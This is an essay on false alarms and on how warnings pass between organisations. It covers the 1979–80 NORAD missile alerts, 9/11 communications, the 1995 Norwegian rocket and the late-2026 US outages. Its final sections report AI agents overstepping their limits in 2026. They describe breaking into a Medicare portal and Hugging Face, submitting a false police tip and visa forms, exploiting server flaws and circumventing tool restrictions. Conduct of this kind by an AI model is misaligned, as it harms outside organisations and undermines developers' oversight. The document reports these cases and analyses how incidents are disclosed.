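The call of March 15, 1980 concerned four real missiles, which Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Launches from there were not unusual, but Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Russian officers faced a similar problem in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on their radar.

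### November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 ballistic missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded with his memo *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown reported that a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning display, and that NORAD's computers had automatically sent it to the other command posts.

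The display was convincing because it was designed to imitate a Soviet attack. It also appeared in several places at once, so officers had no reason to suspect a local glitch, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. An officer who phoned another post to check would have heard that it had the same warning.

According to Brown, officials at SAC and the Pentagon, who had direct lines from the sensors, noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally and showing no launches. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them detected nothing. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference, which concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*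 reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight to judge that no attack was underway.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters had already taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Accounts differ over the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of American nuclear policy, describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reasons to play the incident down, but he was writing in secret to a president who could check, so his version deserves more weight.

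NORAD's staff had seen the danger of testing software on the computer that gave the warnings and had asked for a separate test system, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without advance coordination and warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, so Brown had given this assurance when nobody fully understood the cause.

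### June 3, 1980

A different fault caused the next alarm. The times below are counted from the first false display at about 2:26 a.m. They come from Hart and Goldwater's account and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo that Brown sent to Carter four days after the alarm.

| Minutes | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 | SAC called NORAD, whose screens showed none |
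| Under 2 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their planes to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly landed already | The duty officer opened a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research site that compares the surviving documents, notes that they differ in places, but they agree on what revealed the error. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. Officers at every post decided within minutes that the data were wrong.

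The posts were slower to end the incident than to conclude that the data were false. After they had reached that conclusion, the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the matter and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command followed the checklist for that level of conference and prepared its airborne command post for take-off. The plane left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. Allison would have recognised the pattern, in which one official chose a procedure for his own purpose and other organisations carried out everything attached to it.

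A 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages caused the false warning. It randomly replaced some of the zeros in the filler message with twos, so that 000 missiles became 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, so NORAD had no way of knowing that its messages to everyone else were wrong.

The chip had already failed for a few seconds on May 28, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the alternate post's showed 9,000. After the June 3 false alarm, technicians changed the software to catch a repeat. The false numbers came back on June 6, but the new software did not catch them at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference. The president's command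 plane did not move.

Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and called the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning. He advised being "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

The repairs gave NORAD a display of what it was sending out and a filler message that no longer resembled an attack warning. SAC's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A permanent voice line connected the posts, and NORAD got the separate test computer. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, and the first part was in use by the end of September 1980. Hart and Goldwater complained that warning computers were ordinarily bought under the same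 rules as payroll computers, and that an upgrade typically took five to seven years.

### Two stories with weaker sources

The best-known episode from these alarms appears in Robert Gates's 1996 memoir. Odom wakes Brzezinski with a phone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife because he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour. He is a minute away from calling the president when Odom calls a third time to say that the other warning systems show no launches.

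Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and it is unclear which alarm it describes. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 9, 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980, although a nearly identical text, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), gives the November date. Gates's explanation, a military exercise tape in the computer, fits November. The hour fits June 3, and so does the length of the incident, since three phone calls fit more easily into the half hour of the June alarm than into the six or eight minutes of the November one. Neither of Brown's reports to Carter mentions a call to Brzezinski. Something like the story may well have happened, but the dialogue and the one-minute margin are too uncertain to serve as evidence of how close the United States came to war.

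On September 26, 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. According to UPI (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received several launch warnings at a facility near Moscow and correctly judged them false. Historians can check the American alarms against a Senate investigation and secret memos from the same week, but Petrov's story rests mainly on interviews he gave many years later and on the recollections of other retired officers. These accounts are good evidence that the satellites gave a false alarm, but much weaker evidence of what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, and so of whether he prevented a war.

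### How likely such an alarm is to be real

The example of the suspicious events in the first section can now use real numbers. Let A be the expected number of real attacks in some period, and N the expected number of false alarms that reach a threat assessment conference. If every real attack also leads to such a conference, the probability that a given alarm is real is roughly

A / (A + N)

Hart and Goldwater reported four conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. If the chance of a Soviet attack in a quiet year is 1 in 1,000, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.001 / (0.001 + 2.7), or about 0.04 percent (1 in 2,700).

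Suppose a crisis has made an attack 10 percent likely within the week. The expected number of false alarms in a week is 2.7 / 52, or about 0.05. The same alarm now has about a two-thirds chance of being real (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05)).

The figures for the risk of war are only illustrations, and the calculation rests on other assumptions that may be wrong. One is that four alarms are enough to estimate a rate. They are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 a year, which would put the crisis figure between 43 and 88 percent. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 were not the first. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference in June 1978 that was caused by a computer mistake.

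Another assumption is that false alarms come at the same rate in a crisis as in peacetime. The rate changed even over these 18 months, with 78 possible-threat conferences in all of 1979 and 69 in just the first half of 1980. In a crisis both sides would move forces and adjust sensors, and NORAD already held routine conferences whenever it changed the position or settings of its sensors. If false alarms became five times as frequent, the probability that a warning was real would fall from two-thirds to 28 percent.

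The calculation also leaves out everything the officers know beyond the fact that somebody has called a conference. On June 3 they knew that the sensors had detected nothing. If the sensors would all miss a real mass attack only one time in a thousand, that knowledge cuts the odds that the alarm is real a thousandfold, and even in the crisis week the probability is only about 1 in 500. The effect depends on how much the officers trust the sensors. Officers who suspected that the enemy had blinded the satellites might think that a real attack would go undetected one time in ten, which would raise the probability to about 16 percent.

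The threshold from the first section, F / (F + M), shows which responses make sense at these probabilities. Starting the bombers' engines when the chance of a real attack is 1 in 2,700 is reasonable if losing the bombers on the ground would be at least 2,700 times as bad as a needless scramble, and most military planners would think it is. Launching missiles on an alarm that is two-thirds likely to be real carries a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war because of a faulty chip.

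### Did the checks work or did the country get lucky?

Both alarms ended without disaster, and people have drawn opposite lessons from that. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and events move too fast for anyone to intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Scholars of high-reliability organisations studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents are far rarer than the danger would suggest. They credited the low accident rate to constant training, leaders who put safety first, staff with authority to act on the spot, and plenty of backup.

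The people responsible for the warning system agreed with the optimists. Brown wrote in 1979 that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machines had produced wrong information and that people had judged it correctly. They denied that the United States had been anywhere near nuclear war in June 1980. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses their findings against critics such as the former defense secretary William Perry, who say that land-based missiles are on a hair trigger. The forces that moved in 1980 could also be recalled, and a missile attack conference with the president on the line would still have had to take place before any launch.

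Sagan's answer, as the National Security Archive summarises it, is that the circumstances were favourable. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with the computer fault, or relations with Moscow had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. The likelihood of such a coincidence can be roughly estimated from the Senate figures. Detections that might have been threats led to 147 conferences in 18 months, or about one every four days. If they came at random, the chance of one falling within a particular half hour was about 0.6 percent. With two or three computer errors a year, each lasting as long as the one on June 3, an error and a doubtful detection would coincide about once in 60 to 90 years. The risk is small in any one year but considerable over the life of a nuclear arsenal, and it would be higher in a crisis, when there is more for the sensors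 to detect.

Backups help less when the same fault can affect all of them. If two fully independent sensors each give a false warning in one hour out of ten thousand, both will be wrong together in one hour out of a hundred million. If instead one fault in a hundred affects both sensors, they will be wrong together about a hundred times as often, or one hour out of a million. In November 1979 the displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all carried the same test data, so together they provided only one piece of evidence. The direct feed from the satellites was a separate source, and it showed that the warning was false. The optimists are right that the system contained such a check, and Sagan has a point that much of the apparent backup only repeated the same data.

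The absence of a disastrous mistake in four threat assessment conferences is weak evidence that the procedure was safe. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is statistically compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 53 percent per conference. Nobody thinks the risk was nearly that high, but that judgment comes from knowing how the procedure worked. The 147 possible-threat conferences lower the upper limit to 2 percent, though most of those were minor cases and so are poor evidence about a convincing alarm in a crisis.

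A more useful test is whether the organisations learned from their mistakes, and the record is mixed. No fighters took off in June 1980, and the president's command plane taxied into position without leaving the ground, so officers had learned something from the November false alarm. But the remedy after November dealt with test software and did nothing about faulty chips, and the remedy after June 3 failed within three days. Sagan argues that officials blamed cheap parts and individual errors because they were reluctant to admit design faults. But Brown warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, and he relied on people to catch it. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had written after the November alarm that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

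Hart and Goldwater raised a harder problem that neither camp has answered. Officers at the command posts quickly recognised the bad data, but confusion followed while they looked for its source. The senators asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack just after the stray data. Whatever makes officers quick to dismiss a false alarm would work against them in that case. Blair worried about the opposite error, treating a false alarm as real. He thought the option of launching missiles while under attack, which entered American war plans in the late 1970s, had weakened older safeguards such as waiting for proof that an attack had happened.

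### The outages of November 2026

Officials faced a similar question in November 2026, when several important computer systems in the United States failed within six days.

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft's email and office services, for nearly a day | A software bug dating from July, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity |
| November 13 | Air traffic control communications, which stopped departures nationwide | A faulty router installation in Arkansas |
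| November 16 | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own equipment |
| November 17 | An internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency | Trouble during routine maintenance |
| November 17 | Apple's online services | An internal update |

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple each denied that hackers were involved. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation, and NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports those of JPMorgan Chase and Apple.

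Many people suspected an attack. Posts on social media had predicted a worldwide attack for November 17, and Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was all a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". The air traffic failure also looked like an attack because equipment on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Flooding a system with requests is a common way to disable it on purpose.

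Officials claimed early on to be very sure. In an interview on Sunday, November 15, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that sabotage was "possibly" to blame for the air traffic failure, then that he was 98 percent certain the cause was old equipment. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Serves Up Dizzying Word Salad on Flight Chaos*, a hostile account, quotes him at length. The next day he applied the 98 percent figure to the other outages too and passed on an unnamed expert's theory that advanced AI was overwhelming older systems. He gave no technical evidence for the theory, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). On November 17, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile action, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government could be "fairly confident" there had been no coordinated or state-sponsored attack.

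The evidence so far supports them on the main point. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on December 1 that a technician for the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a router at El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21 and given up. He returned on November 13 and had trouble again, because the fibre-optic line he was connecting to had a fault he did not know about. He "ultimately forced it through", and the router sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line and across the network. Bedford's testimony is in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

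Mullin's figure was still more precise than his evidence allowed. By November 15 the FAA had traced the flood to El Dorado. A technician had been working on the equipment the afternoon it failed, which strongly suggested an accident. But investigators did not yet know why the installation had caused a flood. Technicians had fitted the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. Finding no sign of an intruder after two days is also weak evidence that there was none, because a capable intruder would try to leave no trace. In July, OpenAI had needed about a week to recognise its own agent in the Hugging Face break-in.

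Hawley's argument from coincidence can also be checked with a calculation. If the United States has one outage a week that makes national news, and outages happen independently, the chance of five or more in a given six-day period is about 1 in 500. But a year contains about sixty such periods, so a cluster like this would occur in about one year out of nine. The outages also need not be independent. Clayton blamed the NSA failure on urgent repairs for a flaw that researchers had used AI to find in PHP, a widely used programming language. He thought that many organisations were having trouble because they were all upgrading at once, which would produce clusters of accidents without any attacker. After the first two failures, reporters were also looking for more, and the list grew to include a technology fault that delayed about 150 United Airlines flights on November 16.

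The FAA did not need to know whether the failure was an attack or an accident before it acted. The failure affected 17 of its 22 centres for high-altitude traffic, and stopping departures was the right response to unreliable communications whatever the cause. About 3,500 planes already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled some 12,460 flights that day, not all because of the stop, but the FAA could lift the order as soon as the network recovered, which it did at 8:15 p.m. Retaliating against a foreign government would have required knowing the cause, which nobody knew at that point.

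Finding the fault took longer than in 1980 because investigators had nothing like a satellite feed to compare with the failing system. They depended on the records of companies that might have to pay for the damage. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and Cisco, which made the older routers, replied that the two types work together if properly set up. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new one, said its router had performed as the contractor configured it. Cisco's review also found that L3Harris had been slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. On December 2 Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding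 network logs and asked for an independent investigation. L3Harris told Reuters that FAA officials had been able to read the logs at its headquarters since November 14, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

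## Passing a warning from one organisation to another

The officers who dismissed the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 all worked at military command posts and could join one call within minutes. Often, though, the people who notice a danger work for a different organisation from the people who can act on it, and a warning passed between them may arrive late or never.

An organisation usually wants a warning to go up its own hierarchy first, so that someone senior can decide whether to tell outsiders. This takes time, and any busy person along the way can delay it. Sometimes the person with the warning does not know who should receive it, or sends it to an address that nobody monitors. Secrecy can keep the message from people who need it, or keep them off a shared telephone line. In other cases, nobody has a duty to pass the warning on. On September 11, 2001, the main problem was how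 long warnings took to move up a hierarchy, while among AI companies in 2026 it was often that nobody had a duty to share them.

### The hijack protocol

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. The 9/11 Commission investigated the attacks for Congress and the president. Chapter 1 of its report reconstructs who knew what from tapes, logs and radar data.

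FAA controllers tracked aircraft from 22 regional centres. The fighters belonged to NORAD, which had developed to counter Soviet bombers and still focused on threats from abroad. By 2001 it had only seven sites in the United States, each with two fighters ready to fly. All four hijacked flights were in its north-eastern sector, NEADS, which could call on two of those sites, Otis on Cape Cod and Langley in Virginia.

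The FAA expected a pilot to report a hijacking by radio, or by setting a special code on the transponder, the device that identifies a plane to radar. A request for fighters would then travel along this route:

controller → supervisor → FAA management → hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters → Pentagon command centre → Office of the Secretary of Defense → NORAD headquarters → regional headquarters → NEADS → air base

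The route has nine handovers. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of happening promptly, all nine would be prompt only 63 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, the figure drops to 39 percent. The 95 and 90 percent figures are invented, but they show how a long chain of fairly reliable people can be unreliable.

The planners assumed that a hijacked plane would stay easy to find, that there would be time for all these calls, and that the hijackers would not want to crash. The fighters were to follow discreetly, five miles behind, and watch. There was a shorter link at a lower level, since most FAA centres had a civilian employee who coordinated with NORAD on things like training exercises, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*.

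### What reached the military

| Flight | An FAA centre suspects a hijacking | NEADS hears of the flight | Crash | Warning before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | About 9:20 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 | None of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

At 8:25 a controller in Boston heard a hijacker on American 11 order the passengers not to move. Boston Center's managers reported the hijacking up the chain, as the protocol required, and by 8:32 security staff at FAA headquarters were discussing it on a conference call. Nobody there asked the Pentagon for fighters. At 8:34 the Boston managers began trying the military directly. They tried a former fighter site in Atlantic City, not knowing that NORAD had given it up. When they reached NEADS at 8:38, the person who answered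 asked whether this was "real-world or exercise".

An earlier call from Boston to NEADS might have helped the second tower, though probably not the first. The Otis fighters took off 15 minutes after Boston requested them at 8:38. Later that morning they covered 115 miles to Manhattan in 12 minutes, so the 153 miles from their base would have taken about 16. If they had flown straight there, they could have reached the city at about 9:09, six minutes after the second crash. If Boston had called at 8:25, they could have arrived at about 8:56, between the two crashes. But the pilots would have had no permission to shoot, and a controller had only begun to suspect United 175 three minutes earlier.

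That controller, in New York, was also handling American 11. He was still searching for it when United 175's transponder code changed, and he didn't notice the change for four minutes. At about 8:55 a manager tried to alert the regional managers and was told that they were discussing a hijacked aircraft and would not be disturbed. New York Center phoned NEADS at 9:03, about when the plane hit the South Tower. A timeline elsewhere in the same chapter puts the notice at 9:15, which would also have been too late to stop the plane.

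American 77 vanished from the screens in Indianapolis at 8:56. The controller did not know what had happened in New York and concluded that the plane had crashed. At 9:08 Indianapolis Center asked the Air Force's search and rescue office at Langley to look for the wreckage. One minute later NORAD put the fighters at the same base on battle stations as a backup for New York, without knowing that a third plane was in trouble. The search and rescue office knew that an airliner was missing, but nothing suggests that the news reached the fighter pilots. Indianapolis also told the FAA's regional office, which took 15 minutes to tell FAA headquarters.

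At 9:21 Boston Center wrongly told NEADS that American 11, which had hit the North Tower 35 minutes earlier, was still in the air and heading for Washington. The 9/11 Commission never found the source of the mistake. NEADS sent fighters from Langley to intercept the plane, but the order left out the target's distance and location, and the pilots followed a standard flight plan east over the ocean. NEADS learned that American 77 was missing only because it phoned the FAA's Washington Center at 9:34 to ask about American 11. When American 77 struck the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

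By 9:34 FAA headquarters knew that hijackers had taken United 93. At 9:36 Cleveland Center asked whether anybody had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. The FAA's national command centre in Herndon replied that people well above them had to decide and were working on it. Herndon raised the matter with headquarters 13 minutes later and heard that "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with United 93. Cleveland's military liaison called NEADS, the military's north-east air defence sector, at 10:07, unaware that the plane had crashed four minutes earlier.

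If United 93 had flown on, it could have reached Washington as early as 10:13. NORAD would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find and intercept it and get permission to shoot it down. If FAA headquarters had called at 9:34, NORAD would have had at least 39 minutes.

Senior officials tried to bring the agencies into a single call, but between 9:20 and 9:30 the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each opened a separate teleconference. Before 10:00, none of these included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department. The Pentagon's operators had equipment problems and struggled to find secure phone numbers for the FAA. The FAA representative who joined the Pentagon's call at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers. The White House learned about United 93 from the Secret Service, which was in touch with the FAA, and the Pentagon learned about it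 from the White House.

On 11 September 2001, the FAA did much better when it did not have to act through another agency. At 9:42 Ben Sliney, the operations manager at its command centre in Herndon, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, but it went through a chain of communication that controllers used all day, and about 4,500 planes soon landed safely.

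### The order to shoot

Only the president or the defence secretary could order fighters to shoot down an airliner. Vice President Dick Cheney recalled that he phoned President Bush soon after reaching the White House shelter at about 9:58, and that Bush agreed fighters could shoot. Bush remembered such a conversation, but no document from that morning records it.

Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles from Washington and asked whether fighters could engage it. Cheney said yes, and agreed again when the aide returned to report that the plane was 60 miles away. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service had apparently been following a projection of its course.

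| Time | How far the order had got |
|---|---|
| 10:10 to 10:18 | Cheney gives and repeats the order |
| 10:14 to 10:19 | An officer at the White House relays it to the Pentagon command centre |
| 10:18 to 10:20 | Cheney phones Bush, who confirms it |
| 10:31 | General Larry Arnold, NORAD's regional commander, has his staff send it out by instant message |
| After 10:31 | NEADS reads the message and does not pass it to the pilots |

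The shootdown order reached NEADS but not the pilots. The commander of NEADS said later that he had not understood its ramifications, and two of his senior officers were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots were told only to identify planes by type and tail number. Nobody had told the Langley pilots why they were flying, and when their leader saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of Russian cruise missiles. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had already shot down a couple of aircraft, but neither was true.

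Other fighters had nearly the opposite instructions. The Secret Service had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for planes. An agent with a phone at each ear relayed what he understood to be Cheney's wishes, and the Guard's commander took them to mean "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to the pilot. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about these fighters, and there is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

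The breakdown did no harm, because no hijacked plane was still in the air, and it may have prevented some. At about 10:30 the shelter received reports of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot, but the aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. Officers who hold back an order they do not understand protect people against a false alarm, but they would also delay the response to a real attack. Giving officers permission in advance, known as pre-delegation, would remove both the delay and the protection.

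### How the official accounts changed

In May 2003, NORAD officials testified that the FAA had told NEADS about the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24. They also said the Langley fighters had taken off in response to one or both of these reports. By that account, the military would have had 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 minutes to respond to American 77.

The 9/11 Commission checked the testimony against taped conversations at NEADS and the FAA centres and against logs from the day. United 93 was still flying normally at 9:16, and the hijackers did not attack until 9:28. The 9:24 message was the false report that American 11 was heading for Washington, which had sent up the Langley fighters. Neither the FAA nor the Defense Department had mentioned this response to a plane that no longer existed in any public timeline.

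The correction changes the remedy, because it shows that the country needed a better connection between the FAA and NORAD. Faster fighters or better pilots would have been the remedy if the military had wasted 14 minutes of warning. The FAA has since kept a telephone conference with the military and other agencies open around the clock, so nobody has to find the right recipient before passing on a controller's report. The case also resembles the gap in the U-2 flights over Cuba, where an administration's flattering account misled outsiders for decades. Investigators should be wary of an early timeline that comes only from the organisations whose conduct is in question.

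### The Norwegian rocket

Time pressure explains much of what went wrong on September 11, but a warning can also fail when there are weeks to deliver it. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and about 30 other countries in advance, but the notice never reached the crews of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, in the far north-west. The rocket looked on their screens like a missile from an American submarine, which could have been the start of a larger attack.

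The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. It is uncertain how close the episode came to anything worse. Yeltsin spoke during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when a story about Russian vigilance was useful to him, and some specialists on Russian forces think popular accounts exaggerate the danger.

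Norway did all that could reasonably be expected, but its notice went to diplomats and was lost somewhere between them and the radar station. A sender often cannot see how another government handles messages and has to trust that the office that seems responsible will forward the warning. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data without going through diplomats, but it never opened.

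### AI agents on other people's systems

The FAA and the Russian foreign ministry were public bodies with a duty to protect the people who needed their information. The first sign of an AI emergency, however, may appear in a private company's records. During 2026, several companies that build the most capable AI models disclosed that their AI agents, which can use websites and carry out tasks by themselves, had acted on outside systems in ways nobody intended.

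Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on a tool it was using. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact on the world and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier.

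On July 18 the model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, used a form on the Philadelphia police's page on unsolved murders to say that it might have information about a case. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

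Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. A department spokesman said all of them were incomplete and nobody had processed them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. In both cases, an ordinary filter that nobody had designed with AI agents in mind protected the receiving organisation. A complete application or a more convincing tip might have got through.

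In a more serious case in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 19 and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the warning through emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

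| Step | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | June 19 | July 18 |
| The company finds out | By August 12 (up to 54 days) | September 28 (72 days) |
| The company tells the organisation | September 10 (29 days or more) | October 7 (9 days) |

OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

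Both sides were late with the Australian warning, but the company's share of the delay was much larger. Most of that share came before OpenAI or Anthropic knew that anything had happened. When an agent broke into Hugging Face that July, Hugging Face found and contained it and announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced the agent to its own tests, according to OpenAI's statement in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and found break-ins dating back to April.

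### Who has to report

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that no US federal law required companies to report such incidents. Congress had not defined an incident, set a time limit for investigating one, or said who should investigate. The White House's final framework for overseeing the most powerful models included no process for reporting incidents publicly. The framework was hard even for companies to follow, because officials presented it to selected firms in August without letting them scan or photograph it. The firms have been working largely from memory.

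States have passed reporting laws, but these do not cover cases like Hugging Face. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in at a software company or a false police tip would not normally qualify.

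The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. It defines these to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice under the Act adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how far these duties apply to models that a company uses only in-house, and several of the 2026 incidents began with such models.

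On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, NDTV Profit reports. That same day, Anthropic had contacted the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit for AI, about incidents it had found in late September.

Deadlines of this kind would have helped in only some of these cases. Anthropic's nine days in Philadelphia would have met a limit of 15 days from discovery, while OpenAI's 29 days in Australia would have exceeded it. The limit would not have required either company to discover its incident sooner.

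### The argument over mandatory reporting

Officials who receive warnings want them sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the company's protocols fell short. The officials' best argument is that Services Australia began securing its portal only after it read OpenAI's email, so the flaw stayed open to anyone else who might find it for at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

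Voluntary reporting also lets a company choose what to report. OpenAI disclosed several incidents late because it discovered them late, but it chose not to disclose others at all, according to Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic for a second time whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its tests before July 23, because the company's first reply had not answered the question. A company also sees only its own agents, much as each FAA centre on September 11 knew about one or two planes. Only someone who heard from all the centres could see the pattern.

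Companies respond that early reports can be wrong or dangerous. OpenAI said it delayed because it needed to validate the facts, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on September 16, puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, none of which covered the Australian case.

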